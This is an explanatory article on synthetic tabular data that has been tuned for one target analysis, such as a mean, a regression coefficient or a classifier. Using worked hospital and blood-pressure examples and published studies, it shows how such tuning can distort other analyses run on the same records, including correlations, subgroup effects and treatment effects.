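# Purpose-optimized synthetic data and misleading conclusions in other analyses

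## What synthetic data are and how they are tuned

Synthetic data are artificial records produced by a model, usually one fitted to real records. Statistical offices and hospitals release them in place of confidential files, researchers add them to samples that are too small, and AI developers train and test systems on them. The model, or any other procedure that produces such records, is called a generator. It takes a table with a row for each person and a column for each variable, and produces a new table with the same columns, whose rows do not describe real people.

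No generator reproduces everything in the original data. Many developers therefore first choose the analysis that matters most, such as a prediction model or an estimate of a drug's effect, and then adjust the generator, its settings or its finished records until that analysis gives the right result. The chosen analysis is the target analysis, and the resulting records are tuned synthetic data. Any different analysis later run on the same records is an "other analysis".

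### One table of patients

Imagine a hospital file on 1,200 patients with the same illness. Grouping identical patients together gives ten lines:

| Age | Sex | Treated | Recovered | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | Woman | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| Under 65 | Man | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| Under 65 | Woman | No | Yes | 200 |
| Under 65 | Man | No | Yes | 100 |
| Under 65 | Man | No | No | 100 |
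| 65 or over | Woman | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| 65 or over | Woman | Yes | No | 100 |
| 65 or over | Man | Yes | No | 200 |
| 65 or over | Woman | No | No | 100 |
| 65 or over | Man | No | No | 100 |

The last column gives the joint distribution, which is how often each full combination of values occurs. Women under 65 who went untreated and recovered make up 200 of the 1,200 patients, or one in six. The marginal distribution of a variable describes that variable alone, so for sex it is half women and half men. A conditional distribution describes one variable when others are fixed. The distribution of an outcome y given the other variables X is written P(y | X). Here the probability of recovery is 500 out of 600, or 83%, for patients under 65 and 17% for older patients.

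Correlation measures how closely two variables move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between being 65 or over and recovering is about −0.67. A subgroup difference is a gap between groups of people. For example, 67% of the women recovered, compared with 33% of the men.

A causal effect is the change that the treatment itself brings about, and it is harder to determine from the data. Half of the treated patients recovered, and so did half of the untreated, so the correlation between treatment and recovery is zero. But the hospital treated mostly older patients, who do worse with or without the drug. Among patients under 65, all of the treated recovered, compared with 75% of the untreated. Among older patients, 25% of the treated recovered, compared with none of the untreated. If patients of the same age were otherwise alike, the drug raises the chance of recovery by 25 percentage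 points on average, but a comparison that ignores age shows no effect.

Suppose a generator reproduces age, sex and treatment perfectly but draws each patient's recovery from age and sex alone. Every marginal distribution is still correct, as are the recovery rates of men, women, young and old. But in the synthetic data, 39% of treated patients recover, compared with 61% of untreated patients. An analyst who compared only these two rates would conclude that the drug does harm, while one who compared patients of the same age and sex would conclude that it has no effect.

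### From Rubin's proposal to language models

The statistician Donald Rubin proposed in 1993 that statistical agencies release simulated records in place of confidential ones. He had earlier developed multiple imputation, a method for surveys with missing answers. A model fills each gap several times with plausible draws, and the spread among the completed files shows how uncertain the filled-in values are. Rubin's proposal treated the answers of everyone the survey had not sampled as missing too. According to Reiter's *Synthetic Data*, the agency draws a new sample of people from its list of the population, imputes their answers with models fitted to the real survey, and publishes several such files.

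The first practical use came in 1997, when the US Federal Reserve Board replaced risky monetary values in its Survey of Consumer Finances. The rules for analysing fully artificial files arrived only in 2003. Drechsler and Haensch (2024), in *30 Years of Synthetic Data*, set them out. The analyst runs the same analysis on each of m files and averages the m estimates. The variance of that average is

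T = (1 + 1/m) · b − ū

where b is the variance of the estimates from file to file and ū is the average of the variances that the single files report. An analyst who treats one artificial file as real sees only a single ū and has no measure of b.

The rules hold only if the generator's model is correct and "congenial" to the analysis, which roughly means that the two rest on the same assumptions. Including an unneeded variable in the model does little harm, since it only adds noise, but omitting a relevant one weakens its relationship with the synthetic variable, as happened to treatment in the hospital file. Nobody can foresee every analysis, so Drechsler and Haensch call congeniality "typically a hopeless goal in practice". The usual remedy is to let each variable depend on as many others as possible.

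Agencies did this by building the joint distribution as a chain, generating the first variable, then the second given the first, then the third given both. The US Census Bureau used this method for its synthetic file of American businesses, with a suitable regression for each step. Reiter summarizes the limits by noting that the synthetic data will lack any relationship left out of the synthesis model.

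Computer scientists came to synthetic data by another road. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what an agency releases, gave them a privacy standard that suited artificial records, and neural networks gave them new generators:

- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, one producing records and the other trying to tell them from real ones.
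- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses records into a few hidden numbers and learns to rebuild them, after which fresh hidden numbers yield fresh records.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from real data step by step, and then turns pure noise into new records.

The newest generators of synthetic data are language models. *GReaT*, a 2023 method that *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) takes as representative, fine-tunes GPT-style models to generate realistic table rows. According to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026), as of January 2026 most research effort went into generating data with language models and comparatively little into evaluating that data.

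The change of tools also changed the purpose of synthetic data. Rubin's successors wanted valid estimates with accurate error margins, while the computer scientists mostly wanted data for training prediction models. Drechsler and Haensch note that the computer scientists never aimed to quantify the uncertainty of estimates.

### Fidelity, utility and a test with real data

Fidelity is how closely the synthetic data match the real data statistically, and utility is how well they serve a stated use. Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthetic Tabular Data* that general measures of fidelity exist but no universal definition of utility does, because the same file may be excellent for one task and poor for another. A common check of fidelity is to mix real and synthetic records and see whether a model can tell them apart. Data with a good overall score can still give a bad answer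 to a particular question, as the hospital generator shows.

The standard measure of utility for prediction is "train on synthetic, test on real" (TSTR), which Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017) introduced in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*. They held back part of the real data, trained a GAN on the rest, trained a classifier on the GAN's output, and tested that classifier on the held-back data. On images of handwritten digits, which the GAN generated as sequences, a classifier trained on real data reached 99.1% accuracy and one trained on synthetic data reached 97.5%.

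Given such a pair of scores, Pilgram and El Emam (2025), in *Practical Applications of Synthetic Data Generation*, blame the generator if only the synthetic-trained model does badly, and the real data's unsuitability for the task if both models do. Language models have memorised some public tables word for word, and *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* warns that this leakage probably inflates TSTR scores on them.

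TSTR can also fail to detect what a generator has lost. On the hospital file, the best possible prediction of recovery is right for 1,000 of the 1,200 patients. A classifier trained on output from the generator that ignored treatment would predict recovery for everyone under 65 and no recovery for everyone else. It would also be right for 1,000 patients, so the generator would get the best possible score even though its output had lost the treatment effect.

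Hyland and colleagues wanted data that would serve tasks unknown at the time of training. But their TSTR procedure includes an optional step in which the developer optimises the GAN on the classifier's performance, which is also the measure used to evaluate the synthetic data.

### Three uses

*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of synthetic data and gives each its own condition for success.

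The oldest purpose is to share a stand-in for private data. Write S for the real file, S′ for the synthetic one and f for an analysis. The sharing succeeds if f(S′) is close to f(S) for every analysis the recipient cares about, and an attacker who sees S′ cannot tell whether a given person was in S. Kulynych and colleagues call the sharing narrow-purpose when the controller knows the family of analyses beforehand, as with a set of population counts, and broad-purpose when nobody does, as with health records that many researchers will reuse. They also point out that, in the narrow case, a controller who knows exactly which results people want and can compute them could often publish those results instead of synthetic data.

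A model developer may instead add synthetic records to a training set. The addition succeeds if the model then makes fewer errors on the population where it will be used, whether or not the records replicate anything. The developer can test this on a sample of real, labelled cases from that population. Kulynych and colleagues expect little benefit from a generator fitted only to the developer's existing data, because it adds no new information about people missing from those data.

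The remaining use is to reduce the variance of an estimate, for example by adding generated patients to a clinical trial that recruited too few real ones. The aim is an estimate whose expected squared distance from the true effect θ is smaller than the real patients alone would give. But θ is unknown, so there is no test set to check the estimate against. Ordinary formulas applied to the combined data treat generated patients as real ones, so their confidence intervals can miss θ far more often than they should.

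Researchers disagree about how much a developer must know beforehand. Kulynych and colleagues hold that someone who receives data from a common neural generator generally cannot know which properties of the real data were preserved. Pilgram and El Emam reply, from experience with health data, that developers need not know the later analysis, because generators capture many of the patterns that typical analyses rely on. One of their examples is a synthetic version of 90,514 COVID-19 cases from Ontario. Models predicting death scored 0.945 when trained on the real cases and 0.940 when trained on the synthetic ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. That is a good result for one prediction task, but the hospital file shows that such a result may imply little about other analyses. Their evidence from eight breast cancer trials is more relevant because the researchers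 tried to reproduce the trials' own analyses. Tree-based generators did so reliably, while the quality of the generators they compared varied from trial to trial.

### Where tuning enters

If generators differ that much, whoever makes a synthetic data set needs a criterion for choosing among them. Selecting a generator is one of several steps at which a chosen analysis can shape the data set.

- Before any training, someone decides which variables to include. Researchers who want access to the Scottish Longitudinal Study, which links census data to health and death records, can request synthetic files made for their research question, containing only the variables it needs.
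- The developer may produce several candidates and keep the one with the best score. The system in *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) automates this: a language model designs strategies for synthesis, and a local validation step helps to select among the candidates. Hyland and colleagues did it by hand when they used a validation set to decide which stage of the GAN's training to take records from.
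- During training, a penalty can push the generator towards a property the developer wants. *CuTS* (2023) lets users specify logical rules, statistics to alter, and effects on models that others will train on the data. For fairness, Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, put the idea as an optimisation: among all distributions that meet a fairness threshold, find the one closest to the distribution the generator learned. The records then depart from the real ones on purpose.
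- A reward works in the opposite direction from a penalty, by reinforcing output that scores well. Lin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReTabSyn*, train a table generator this way. They argue that copying the whole joint distribution can be overkill when data are scarce, and that the generator should put P(y | X), the link between people's characteristics and the outcome, first.
- Once the records exist, the developer can still correct them. In rejection sampling, the generator writes more records than anyone needs and the developer discards some until the remainder has the right make-up, for instance enough members of a group that the original survey under-represented.
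- With a language model, the wording of the prompt is itself a setting. Abdel-Azim and colleagues treat a prompt as a condition, like fixing age or sex in the hospital file, so a change of wording can change the distribution from which the records come.

Lin and colleagues have a reasonable case. A generator trained on little data will get something wrong, so it makes sense to prioritize getting the important thing right. But the synthetic file has the same columns as the original, and users can't tell from its format which relationships the developer prioritized. Someone else may use it to look for a correlation, a difference between men and women, or the effect of a drug. How far can tuning for one analysis mislead that person in another, and how could the error be detected?

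## Correcting one estimate: the simplest case

The simplest kind of tuning changes the finished records until one number comes out right. Suppose a survey covers 800 young people with a mean blood pressure of 120 and 200 old people with a mean of 150, so that the overall mean is 126. A generator reproduces the young correctly but gives the old a mean of 135, which lowers the overall mean to 123. To correct the overall mean, the developer adds 3 to the blood pressure in every record.

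| | Real data | Generator | After adding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 800 young | 120 | 120 | 123 |
| Mean of the 200 old | 150 | 135 | 138 |
| Overall mean | 126 | 123 | 126 |
| Gap between old and young | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Share of people above 140 | 19% | 8% | 12% |

The overall mean is now exact, but the mean for the young, which was correct before, is now wrong. The mean for the old is still 12 points too low, and the gap between the groups is half what it should be. The last row assumes that readings in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Counting people with high blood pressure in the corrected file would miss more than a third of them overall, but would give 36 cases among the young where the real data have 18.

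The correction still helps somewhat, because it moves the old group's mean closer to its real value. Whether the file as a whole improves depends on how error is measured. Averaged over all 1,000 people, the squared error of the group means falls from 45 to 36, but the absolute error rises from 3 to 4.8.

### One mean, many files

With these group sizes, the overall mean is 0.8 × (mean of the young) + 0.2 × (mean of the old), and any pair of group means that gives 126 passes the developer's test. Both groups could have a mean of 126. The young could also have 130.5 and the old 108, which reverses the relationship between age and blood pressure. The developer could instead reach 126 by deleting young people until the old made up 40% of the file, which would leave the group means unchanged but make the age structure badly wrong. Adding 15 to the blood pressures of the old alone would repair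 everything, but only a developer who had compared the two age groups would know to do it.

The last two options correspond to a distinction in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), which splits the error of an average into two parts. One part arises because the file contains the wrong mix of people, and the other because people of a given kind have the wrong values. Weighting the records to match known population shares removes only as much of the first part as the weighted variables explain. The blood pressure file already had the right age mix, so weights based on the true age shares would leave the mean at 123.

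Matching one result constrains a file very little. The hospital file's four yes/no variables have 16 combinations, whose shares must add up to one, so 15 numbers are free to vary. Fixing one result leaves 14. In a file with 20 yes/no variables, it leaves 1,048,574 out of 1,048,575.

Matching every marginal distribution is a much stronger requirement, but the hospital generator met it and still lost the treatment effect. A file can match them all and contain no relationships between variables. To add a variable, some generators use a decision tree to sort the real records into groups by their other values, then copy the new value from a random real record in the matching group. Chapelle and Sedki (2026) prove in *Sequential versus fully conditional specification for tree-based synthesis of health data* that if the other variables follow their real distribution, the new variable's marginal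 distribution is correct whatever the tree looks like. This holds even for a tree that never splits, which would draw blood pressure without regard to age.

### Why flexible generators miss simple numbers

A neural network that generates synthetic data can get even a simple average wrong, because every flexible model has to trade variance against bias. A generator that follows its training records too closely reproduces their accidents and would produce something quite different if trained on another sample, which is called variance. A generator that smooths too much loses real patterns, which is called bias. Developers choose the amount of smoothing that does best on one criterion, such as prediction error. Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* that no single choice can be best for every quantity someone may later calculate. The mean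 of age, for instance, needs no smoothing, because the plain average of the real ages is already a good estimate.

This affects the standard error, which is the typical scatter of an estimate from one sample to the next. In ordinary analysis it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so a hundred times the data cuts it to a tenth. That rate is n⁻ᵃ with a = 0.5. For an estimate from a neural generator, a can be much smaller, and the usual formulas, which use 0.5, then greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

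Decruyenaere and colleagues measured this using simulated data about an invented disease, so they knew every true value. The data had five variables: age, disease stage, a biomarker, therapy and death. They drew 200 samples at each of five sizes from 50 to 5,000 patients, trained several generators on each sample, and had each generator produce as many synthetic patients as its training sample contained. Some generators were statistical, such as Synthpop, an R package that models one variable after another with regressions. Others were neural networks, CTGAN and TVAE, which adapt the GAN and the VAE to tables.

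They then tested a true hypothesis, that the mean age equals its real value. A test at the 5% level should reject it in 5% of samples, and each such rejection is a type I error, the report of an effect that does not exist. With ordinary standard errors, the rejection rate for synthetic data exceeded 5%, and for the neural generators it rose with sample size. With 5,000 patients, the standard error of mean age from an untuned CTGAN was 96% too small. If the estimates are normally distributed around the true value, a test using that standard error would reject the true hypothesis about 93% of the time.

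Part of the problem has a simple remedy, which Raab, Nowok and Dibben proposed in 2016. Let m be the number of synthetic records (and not, as in Rubin's rules, the number of files). An estimate from synthetic data varies because the n real people were a random sample, which contributes a variance of σ²/n, and because the m synthetic people are a random draw from the generator, which contributes σ²/m. The usual formula includes only the second. The correct standard error is therefore

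σ · √(1/m + 1/n) = (σ/√m) · √(1 + m/n)

so the analyst multiplies the reported value by √(1 + m/n). When m equals n this widens every interval by 41%. An analyst who omits the factor will raise a false alarm about 17% of the time, even if the generator is perfect.

In the simulation, the factor brought the type I error back to roughly 5% for the statistical generators, with some loss of power to detect real effects, but not for the neural ones. The results were similar for American census data, where Decruyenaere and colleagues treated 45,222 people as the whole population and repeatedly sampled 5,000. They measured coverage, the share of confidence intervals that contain the true value, which should be 95%. For mean age, widening the intervals by the factor raised coverage from 12% to 13% for an untuned CTGAN and from 84% to 95% for Synthpop. For the effect of age on income, it raised coverage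 from 59% to 77% for CTGAN and from 71% to 87% for Synthpop. So even for a statistical generator, the factor is only a minimum correction if the generator models some variables flexibly.

Both experiments used small, simple tables, for which neural networks may be a poor choice, and neither included diffusion models or language models. The researchers expect the same problem with those models, because their trade-offs are also optimized for a single criterion.

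The simulation also happens to test the effect of tuning. The researchers chose settings for CTGAN and TVAE by maximising a similarity score that compares real and synthetic data one variable at a time and averages the results. The table gives that score for 5,000 patients, next to the average error in two regression coefficients, where −100% means that the effect has vanished.

| Generator | Similarity score | Error in effect of age on stage | Error in effect of age on death |
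|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN, default settings | 0.933 | +12% | +22% |
| CTGAN, tuned | 0.988 | −100% | −98% |
| TVAE, default settings | 0.983 | −4% | +15% |
| TVAE, tuned | 0.998 | −43% | −36% |

Tuning raised the similarity scores of both generators but weakened or erased the relationships between variables. The researchers suggest that CTGAN may have failed because the score gives no priority to these relationships. The comparison can't settle this, because the tuned and default versions also ran on different software. But anyone who used the score to choose between the two CTGANs would have picked the one in which age had no effect on disease.

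### Shifting the records

A year later, most of the same group proposed a correction in *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024). They start from three differences that separate a synthetic estimate from the truth: the real sample differs from the population, the generator differs from the real sample, and the synthetic file differs from the generator. The factor √(1 + m/n) accounts for the first and third. Nobody has a formula for the second, so the method removes it.

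To correct a mean, the developer trains the generator as usual and draws a very large file from it, say a million records, to find the generator's mean. The developer subtracts this from the mean of the real data and adds the difference to every synthetic value. This is the step that added 3 to every blood pressure reading. The network does not need retraining.

A regression coefficient takes more work. Let Y be the outcome, A an exposure such as a therapy, and X the other variables in the regression. The coefficient θ is the change in Y that goes with a one-unit change in A when X stays the same. The procedure has four steps:

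1. For every real patient, the developer has the generator produce many records with that patient's X, and averages them to get the generator's expected exposure, E[A | X], and expected outcome, E[Y | X].
2. The developer subtracts these expectations from the patient's real values, which leaves the part of A and the part of Y that X does not explain, and computes the slope of the second on the first.
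3. The developer computes the same slope on a very large file from the generator. The real slope minus the generator's slope is the error b.
4. The developer adds b(A − E[A | X]) to the outcome of every synthetic record.

In the simulation from the 2024 work, a therapy lowers blood pressure by 20 points, and half the patients at every disease stage receive it. Suppose a generator reproduced only 12 of those points. Then b is −8. For treated patients, A − E[A | X] is 1 − 0.5, so the developer subtracts 4 from their blood pressure. For untreated patients it is 0 − 0.5, so the developer adds 4. The difference between the groups grows from 12 to 20. The changes cancel out within each stage, so the average blood pressure at each stage does not change.

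After the shift, an analyst can run an ordinary regression and multiply the standard error by √(1 + m/n). The theory behind this requires the generator's error in the quantities that enter the formula to shrink faster than n^(−¼), and the developer should estimate b on records not used to train the generator.

### What the shift does to everything else

The shift rewrites the outcome column, and other analyses use that column too. Take a variable Z that is in the file but not in X. Write r for A − E[A | X]. The new outcome is Y + br, and its covariance with Z, the raw quantity behind a correlation, is

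Cov(Y + br, Z) = Cov(Y, Z) + b · Cov(r, Z)

Since r averages to zero at every value of X, it has no covariance with anything that X determines. Only the part of Z that X does not explain can matter, so

Cov(r, Z) = E[Cov(A, Z | X)]

The covariance between the outcome and Z therefore changes by b times the average covariance between the exposure and Z among people with the same X. If Z is part of X, or is unrelated to the exposure among people with the same X, the covariance stays the same. Otherwise it changes by an amount the developer never checked.

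Let Z be regular exercise. Suppose that at every disease stage half the patients exercise, including 70% of the treated and 30% of the untreated. The covariance between therapy and exercise is then 0.1, and with b at −8 the covariance between exercise and blood pressure changes by −0.8. People who exercise are mostly treated, so their average blood pressure falls by 1.6 points, and the average for the others rises by 1.6. The difference between the two groups shifts by 3.2 points, although the developer only meant to correct the therapy estimate.

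This may be an improvement. If the generator's only fault was to weaken the therapy effect, the gap between exercisers and others was also off by 3.2 points, and the shift corrects both. But the generator may have shifted some of the therapy's benefit to exercise, as flexible models can when two variables are correlated. Then the exercise gap might already have been right, and the correction would make it wrong. The target coefficient is the same in both cases.

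The shift also adds the same b to the therapy effect in every subgroup. Suppose the generator gave the therapy an effect of −20 among women and −4 among men, when both should be −20. The average is −12, so b is −8 and the corrected effects are −28 and −12. The effect for men is still wrong, and the effect for women, which was right, is now wrong too. The same problem arose with means in the blood pressure example.

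### How well the correction worked

Decruyenaere and colleagues tried the method on a simulated disease with 250 samples at each of five sizes, again from 50 to 5,000. The coverage of intervals for mean age had been falling as the samples grew, and after the correction it was close to 95% at every size for both CTGAN and TVAE. The convergence exponents, which should be 0.5, explain why:

| Estimate | Generator | Exponent before | Exponent after |
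|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | CTGAN | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Mean age | TVAE | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Effect of therapy | CTGAN | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Effect of therapy | TVAE | 0.09 | 0.46 |

With an exponent of 0.01, a hundred times as many patients barely improved precision. For the effect of therapy, coverage reached 95% with TVAE but stayed below it with CTGAN. The researchers think the shortfall arose because they trained the generator and estimated b on the same records. Early trials had suggested that splitting the data would do more harm than good. The method also failed in 82 of 1,250 runs with another version of TVAE, mostly at the smallest sample size, because the generator's output omitted some of the real disease stages.

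They then used the International Stroke Trial, one of the largest randomised trials in acute stroke, with 19,285 complete cases. They treated these patients as the whole population, so the true difference was known. The risk of death at six months was 0.9 percentage points lower with aspirin. The researchers imagined an institution that has only 500 of the patients and publishes 500 synthetic ones. Of the first 15 confidence intervals from uncorrected synthetic data, 7 missed the true difference, even though the factor √(1 + m/n) had already widened them. After the correction, all 15 contained it, as did the 15 from real data. Fifteen intervals are few, but the full set of 100 repetitions gave similar results, with coverage for the death rate in the aspirin group close to 95% at all sample sizes.

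The trial correction shifted the death rate with aspirin and the death rate without it. An analyst estimating the effect of aspirin among patients over 80 would get no such guarantee. Adding a constant, as the method prescribes for a mean, also turns the file's 0s and 1s for death into values such as 0.02 and 1.02, which many programs for yes/no outcomes will reject.

There is little published evidence on other analyses. The researchers report that the overall similarity between real and synthetic data rose slightly after the correction, for example from 0.929 to 0.933 for CTGAN at 5,000 patients. In their 2023 work, however, they calculated this score one variable at a time, and a score calculated that way cannot detect changes in the relationships between variables. The simulation was also unlikely to reveal the side effect on covariances. Therapy was random in the simulation, so apart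 from chance variation in generating the data, it had no covariance with age, the only variable outside the regression.

The main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that whoever makes the data must know which analyses others will run on them. The maker must also have a formula for how sensitive each estimate is to small changes in the data, and some quantities, such as an individual prediction, have no formula of the required kind. Pilgram and El Emam hold that developers need not know the later analysis, but their evidence comes largely from prediction scores and from reproducing trial analyses. The Ghent results suggest the opposite for confidence intervals from neural generators.

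### Correcting many estimates at once

If correcting one estimate leaves the other analyses unprotected, the obvious next step is to correct several at once. The 2024 work left this to future research. It pointed to kernel debiased plug-in estimation, which corrects all sufficiently smooth quantities together without a formula for each, but its inventors designed it for real data.

Developers often correct the marginal distributions of all variables after generating synthetic data. *SemaPop* (2026), which generates artificial populations from written descriptions of people, tested the side effects of this correction. It adjusted the marginals towards set targets with increasing strength in two models, only one of which had been trained to match marginals. Mild correction helped both. Stronger correction made the model without that training less accurate in the relationships between pairs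 of variables, and even in its marginals. The targets were hypothetical or came from the same synthetic reference population, so the experiment shows how the side effect arises but not how large it would be against a real census.

Keret and Shojaie (2025), in *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression*, go further and correct every pairwise relationship. They object to the 2024 method because it requires the data holder to anticipate and work with each researcher. In their scheme, the holder releases a general-purpose synthetic file and one extra table, the Gram matrix, which gives the sum of products for every pair of columns in the real data. For 20 columns, it has 210 distinct entries.

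For the blood pressure survey, the relevant entries are the number of people (1,000), the number of old people (200), the total of all readings (126,000) and the total among old people (30,000). From these, anyone can work out that the mean is 150 for old people and 120 for young people, a gap of 30. In general, the matrix is enough to compute every mean, variance and correlation exactly, and every ordinary linear regression on the original columns, so these analyses don't need the synthetic file.

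The synthetic file matters for regressions that the matrix can't determine, such as logistic regression for yes/no outcomes and Poisson regression for counts. Here the analyst first computes the ordinary linear regression from the matrix. Its coefficients, θ, are exact for the real sample but belong to the wrong kind of model. The analyst then looks for the coefficients β of the right model that satisfy

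average over synthetic records of {xᵀθ − μ(xᵀβ)} · x = 0

where x is a record's explanatory variables and μ is the curve of the logistic or Poisson model. In words, the curve's predictions must agree with the linear predictions on average, both overall and when weighted by each explanatory variable. The synthetic outcome column does not appear in the equation. The method therefore avoids the generator's hardest task, P(y | X), and relies on it only for the mix of explanatory variables, which the holder has already rescaled to match the real matrix.

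The authors tested this on simulated data sets of 200 and 500 records with 20 coefficients each, repeating each set-up 500 times. For a Poisson coefficient whose true value was 0.9, the ordinary analysis of GAN-generated data with 200 records gave 0.23 on average, and the new method gave 0.90. Across the ten coefficients reported in the main text for each set-up, the new method's coverage ranged from 91% to 97%. Even with 20,000 real and 20,000 synthetic records from Synthpop, the ordinary analysis still gave 0.82 for the same coefficient.

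This is progress because the holder no longer needs to know which regression a researcher will run. But it preserves only relationships between pairs of the original columns. The matrix can't show, for example, whether the gap between old and young is larger for men than for women, because that depends on three columns at once. Keret and Shojaie list such interactions among the method's current limitations, along with transformed variables such as the square of age. The matrix also creates a privacy risk. Someone who had it with and without one person's data could recover that person's whole record from the difference. Keret and Shojaie argue that reconstructing records is impractical when there are many more people than columns, but they can't formally guarantee it.

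A holder who wants to preserve more relationships can list them. *Workload-Preserving Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Causal Inference via Maximum-Entropy Calibration* (2026) describes a method that measures a list of statistics with noise added for privacy, constructs a distribution that reproduces the noisy values, and samples records from it. However, a privacy guarantee mathematically limits how many statistics a release can get right. A good train-on-synthetic score also doesn't guarantee a correct treatment effect, as the hospital file showed. *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference* (2026) explains the same failure in generators based on GANs and language models. Because of this failure, some developers train their generators with a penalty for getting the effect wrong.

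Other researchers leave the synthetic records as they are and correct the conclusions. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) builds on methods that combine a set of real observations with a larger set of model-generated ones and use the real ones to find the error in the rest. This requires some real data, so it can't help someone who received a synthetic file because the real one is confidential.

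*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) describes a method that needs no real data on the question being studied. The researcher collects earlier questions that have both real and synthetic answers, measures how far apart the answers were, and makes the interval for the new question wide enough to cover errors of that size. The basic guarantee holds however bad the generator is, as long as the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one. The paper extends the guarantee to some departures from this condition. A polling firm that has asked hundreds of similar questions may come close to meeting the condition, but a researcher who uses a synthetic hospital file to study a drug that nobody has examined in it before has no earlier errors to measure.

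## Tuning for prediction

Most people who build generators for tabular data want a classifier trained on the synthetic records to predict well for real people, and are not trying to get one mean or coefficient right. Such a classifier only has to learn how one outcome depends on the other columns, so many developers doubt that a generator should use scarce data to copy anything else.

### What a classifier needs from the data

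Xu, Sun and Cheng (2023), in *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation*, worked out what a classifier loses by learning from synthetic records. Take a yes/no outcome. Write η(x) for the real probability of a yes among people with characteristics x, and η̃(x) for the same probability in the synthetic data. Train the same type of classifier twice, once on unlimited real records and once on unlimited synthetic ones. The utility gap U is the difference between their error rates on real people. Lin and colleagues, who built their generator ReTabSyn on this theory, state the result as

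U ≤ C₁ · d(P_X, P̃_X) + C₂ · ‖η̃ − η‖

The feature mismatch, d(P_X, P̃_X), is the distance between the real and synthetic mixes of characteristics. The regression mismatch, ‖η̃ − η‖, is the typical difference between the two probabilities across real people. The constants depend on the type of classifier.

The feature mismatch drops out if the two mixes are identical. It also drops out for mixes that differ by any amount if the classifier is flexible enough to express the best possible rule and that rule is the same in both files. In the invented example below, the synthetic data have exactly the right chance of a high income at every age, but the age groups are the wrong size.

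| Age | Chance of high income | Share of real people | Share of synthetic people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Middle-aged | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Old | 10% | 10% | 40% |

A classifier that can treat each age group separately learns the same rule from either file. It predicts a high income for the middle-aged only, and is wrong about 10% of real people. If the classifier can use only one age cut-off, it has to group the middle-aged with either the young or the old. Trained on the real file, it groups them with the old, who are few, and is wrong about 18% of real people. Trained on the synthetic file, it groups them with the young and is wrong about 42%.

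The original bound is less demanding than the restated one. It splits the regression mismatch into two parts, and only one of them remains for a sufficiently flexible classifier. That part counts the cases where real and synthetic data favour opposite predictions, so the synthetic probability can be wrong as long as it stays on the right side of 50%. A generator that turns a 60% chance of a high income into 95% does not worsen such a classifier's predictions, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know that chance.

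Lin and colleagues argue that prioritizing P(y | X) is a robust strategy when the later task is unknown. The theory only partly supports this, because Xu and colleagues' worst-case bound for an unknown classifier still depends on the feature mismatch. The bound also covers only classifiers for the same outcome, so it doesn't apply to a question about two other columns. Matching the full distribution is sufficient but not necessary for good prediction. In Xu and colleagues' simulation with four ordinary generators, the one whose output was closest to the real distribution also produced the best classifiers.

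### ReTabSyn step by step

ReTabSyn, which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, turns this argument into a training procedure.

1. The developer enlarges the real file. For a file of up to 128 rows, the program adds 30 artificial rows per real row, each a point between two similar rows that share the same categories. Larger files get fewer additions.
2. The developer trains a GReaT model as the base generator, by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on rows written out as text, such as "job is CEO, income is >=50k". The program shuffles the columns each time so that the model learns no fixed order.
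3. The program makes one pair for every training row, consisting of the row itself and a spoiled copy. With probability 0.7 it spoils the outcome and leaves everything else alone, so that a 32-year-old clerk who earns under $50,000 becomes the same clerk earning more. Otherwise it picks two strongly correlated features and changes one of them.
4. Preference optimization then teaches the generator to favour the original. The model sees the unchanged columns and learns to make the true value more likely, relative to the spoiled one, than the base generator did.

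For each pair, the main part of the loss in the last step is

−log σ(β · Δ)

Here Δ is the log odds of the true value against the spoiled one in the tuned model, minus the same log odds in the base model. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and Lin and colleagues set β to 0.1. An extra penalty discourages the tuned model from making a true value less likely than it was in the base model.

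Earlier systems used a separate classifier to evaluate the generated rows. Lin and colleagues don't use one because a classifier trained on scarce data is itself unreliable. In their tests, two variants with such a classifier predicted worse.

Minimizing the loss does not generally give correct probabilities. Suppose that 70% of people with certain characteristics have a high income, and that the base generator already writes "high" for 70% of them. In the pairs for these people, "high" is the preferred value 70% of the time, so the loss is smallest where σ(βΔ) = 0.7, which means the change in log-odds, Δ, is about 8.5. That change would raise the share of high incomes from 70% to 99.99%. The extra penalty and the short training (three passes over the data) work against this, and I know of no sign in the results that it happened. But the main prediction score, the AUROC, would hardly reveal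 it, because it depends only on whether the classifier ranks people in the right order.

### Prediction and correlation results

Lin and colleagues compared ReTabSyn with other generators on ten public data sets. They trained the generators on 32 to 512 real rows, drew 1,024 synthetic rows from each, trained six types of classifier on those rows, and scored them on real test cases. ReTabSyn had the highest AUROC of the neural generators throughout this range. With the fewest real rows, classifiers trained on its output did better than those trained on the real rows. ReTabSyn also led when the outcome was rare, and when the training and test cases came from different groups. For example, when the training cases were male passengers of the Titanic and the test cases were women, classifiers trained on its output scored 0.860, compared with 0.862 for classifiers trained on real data.

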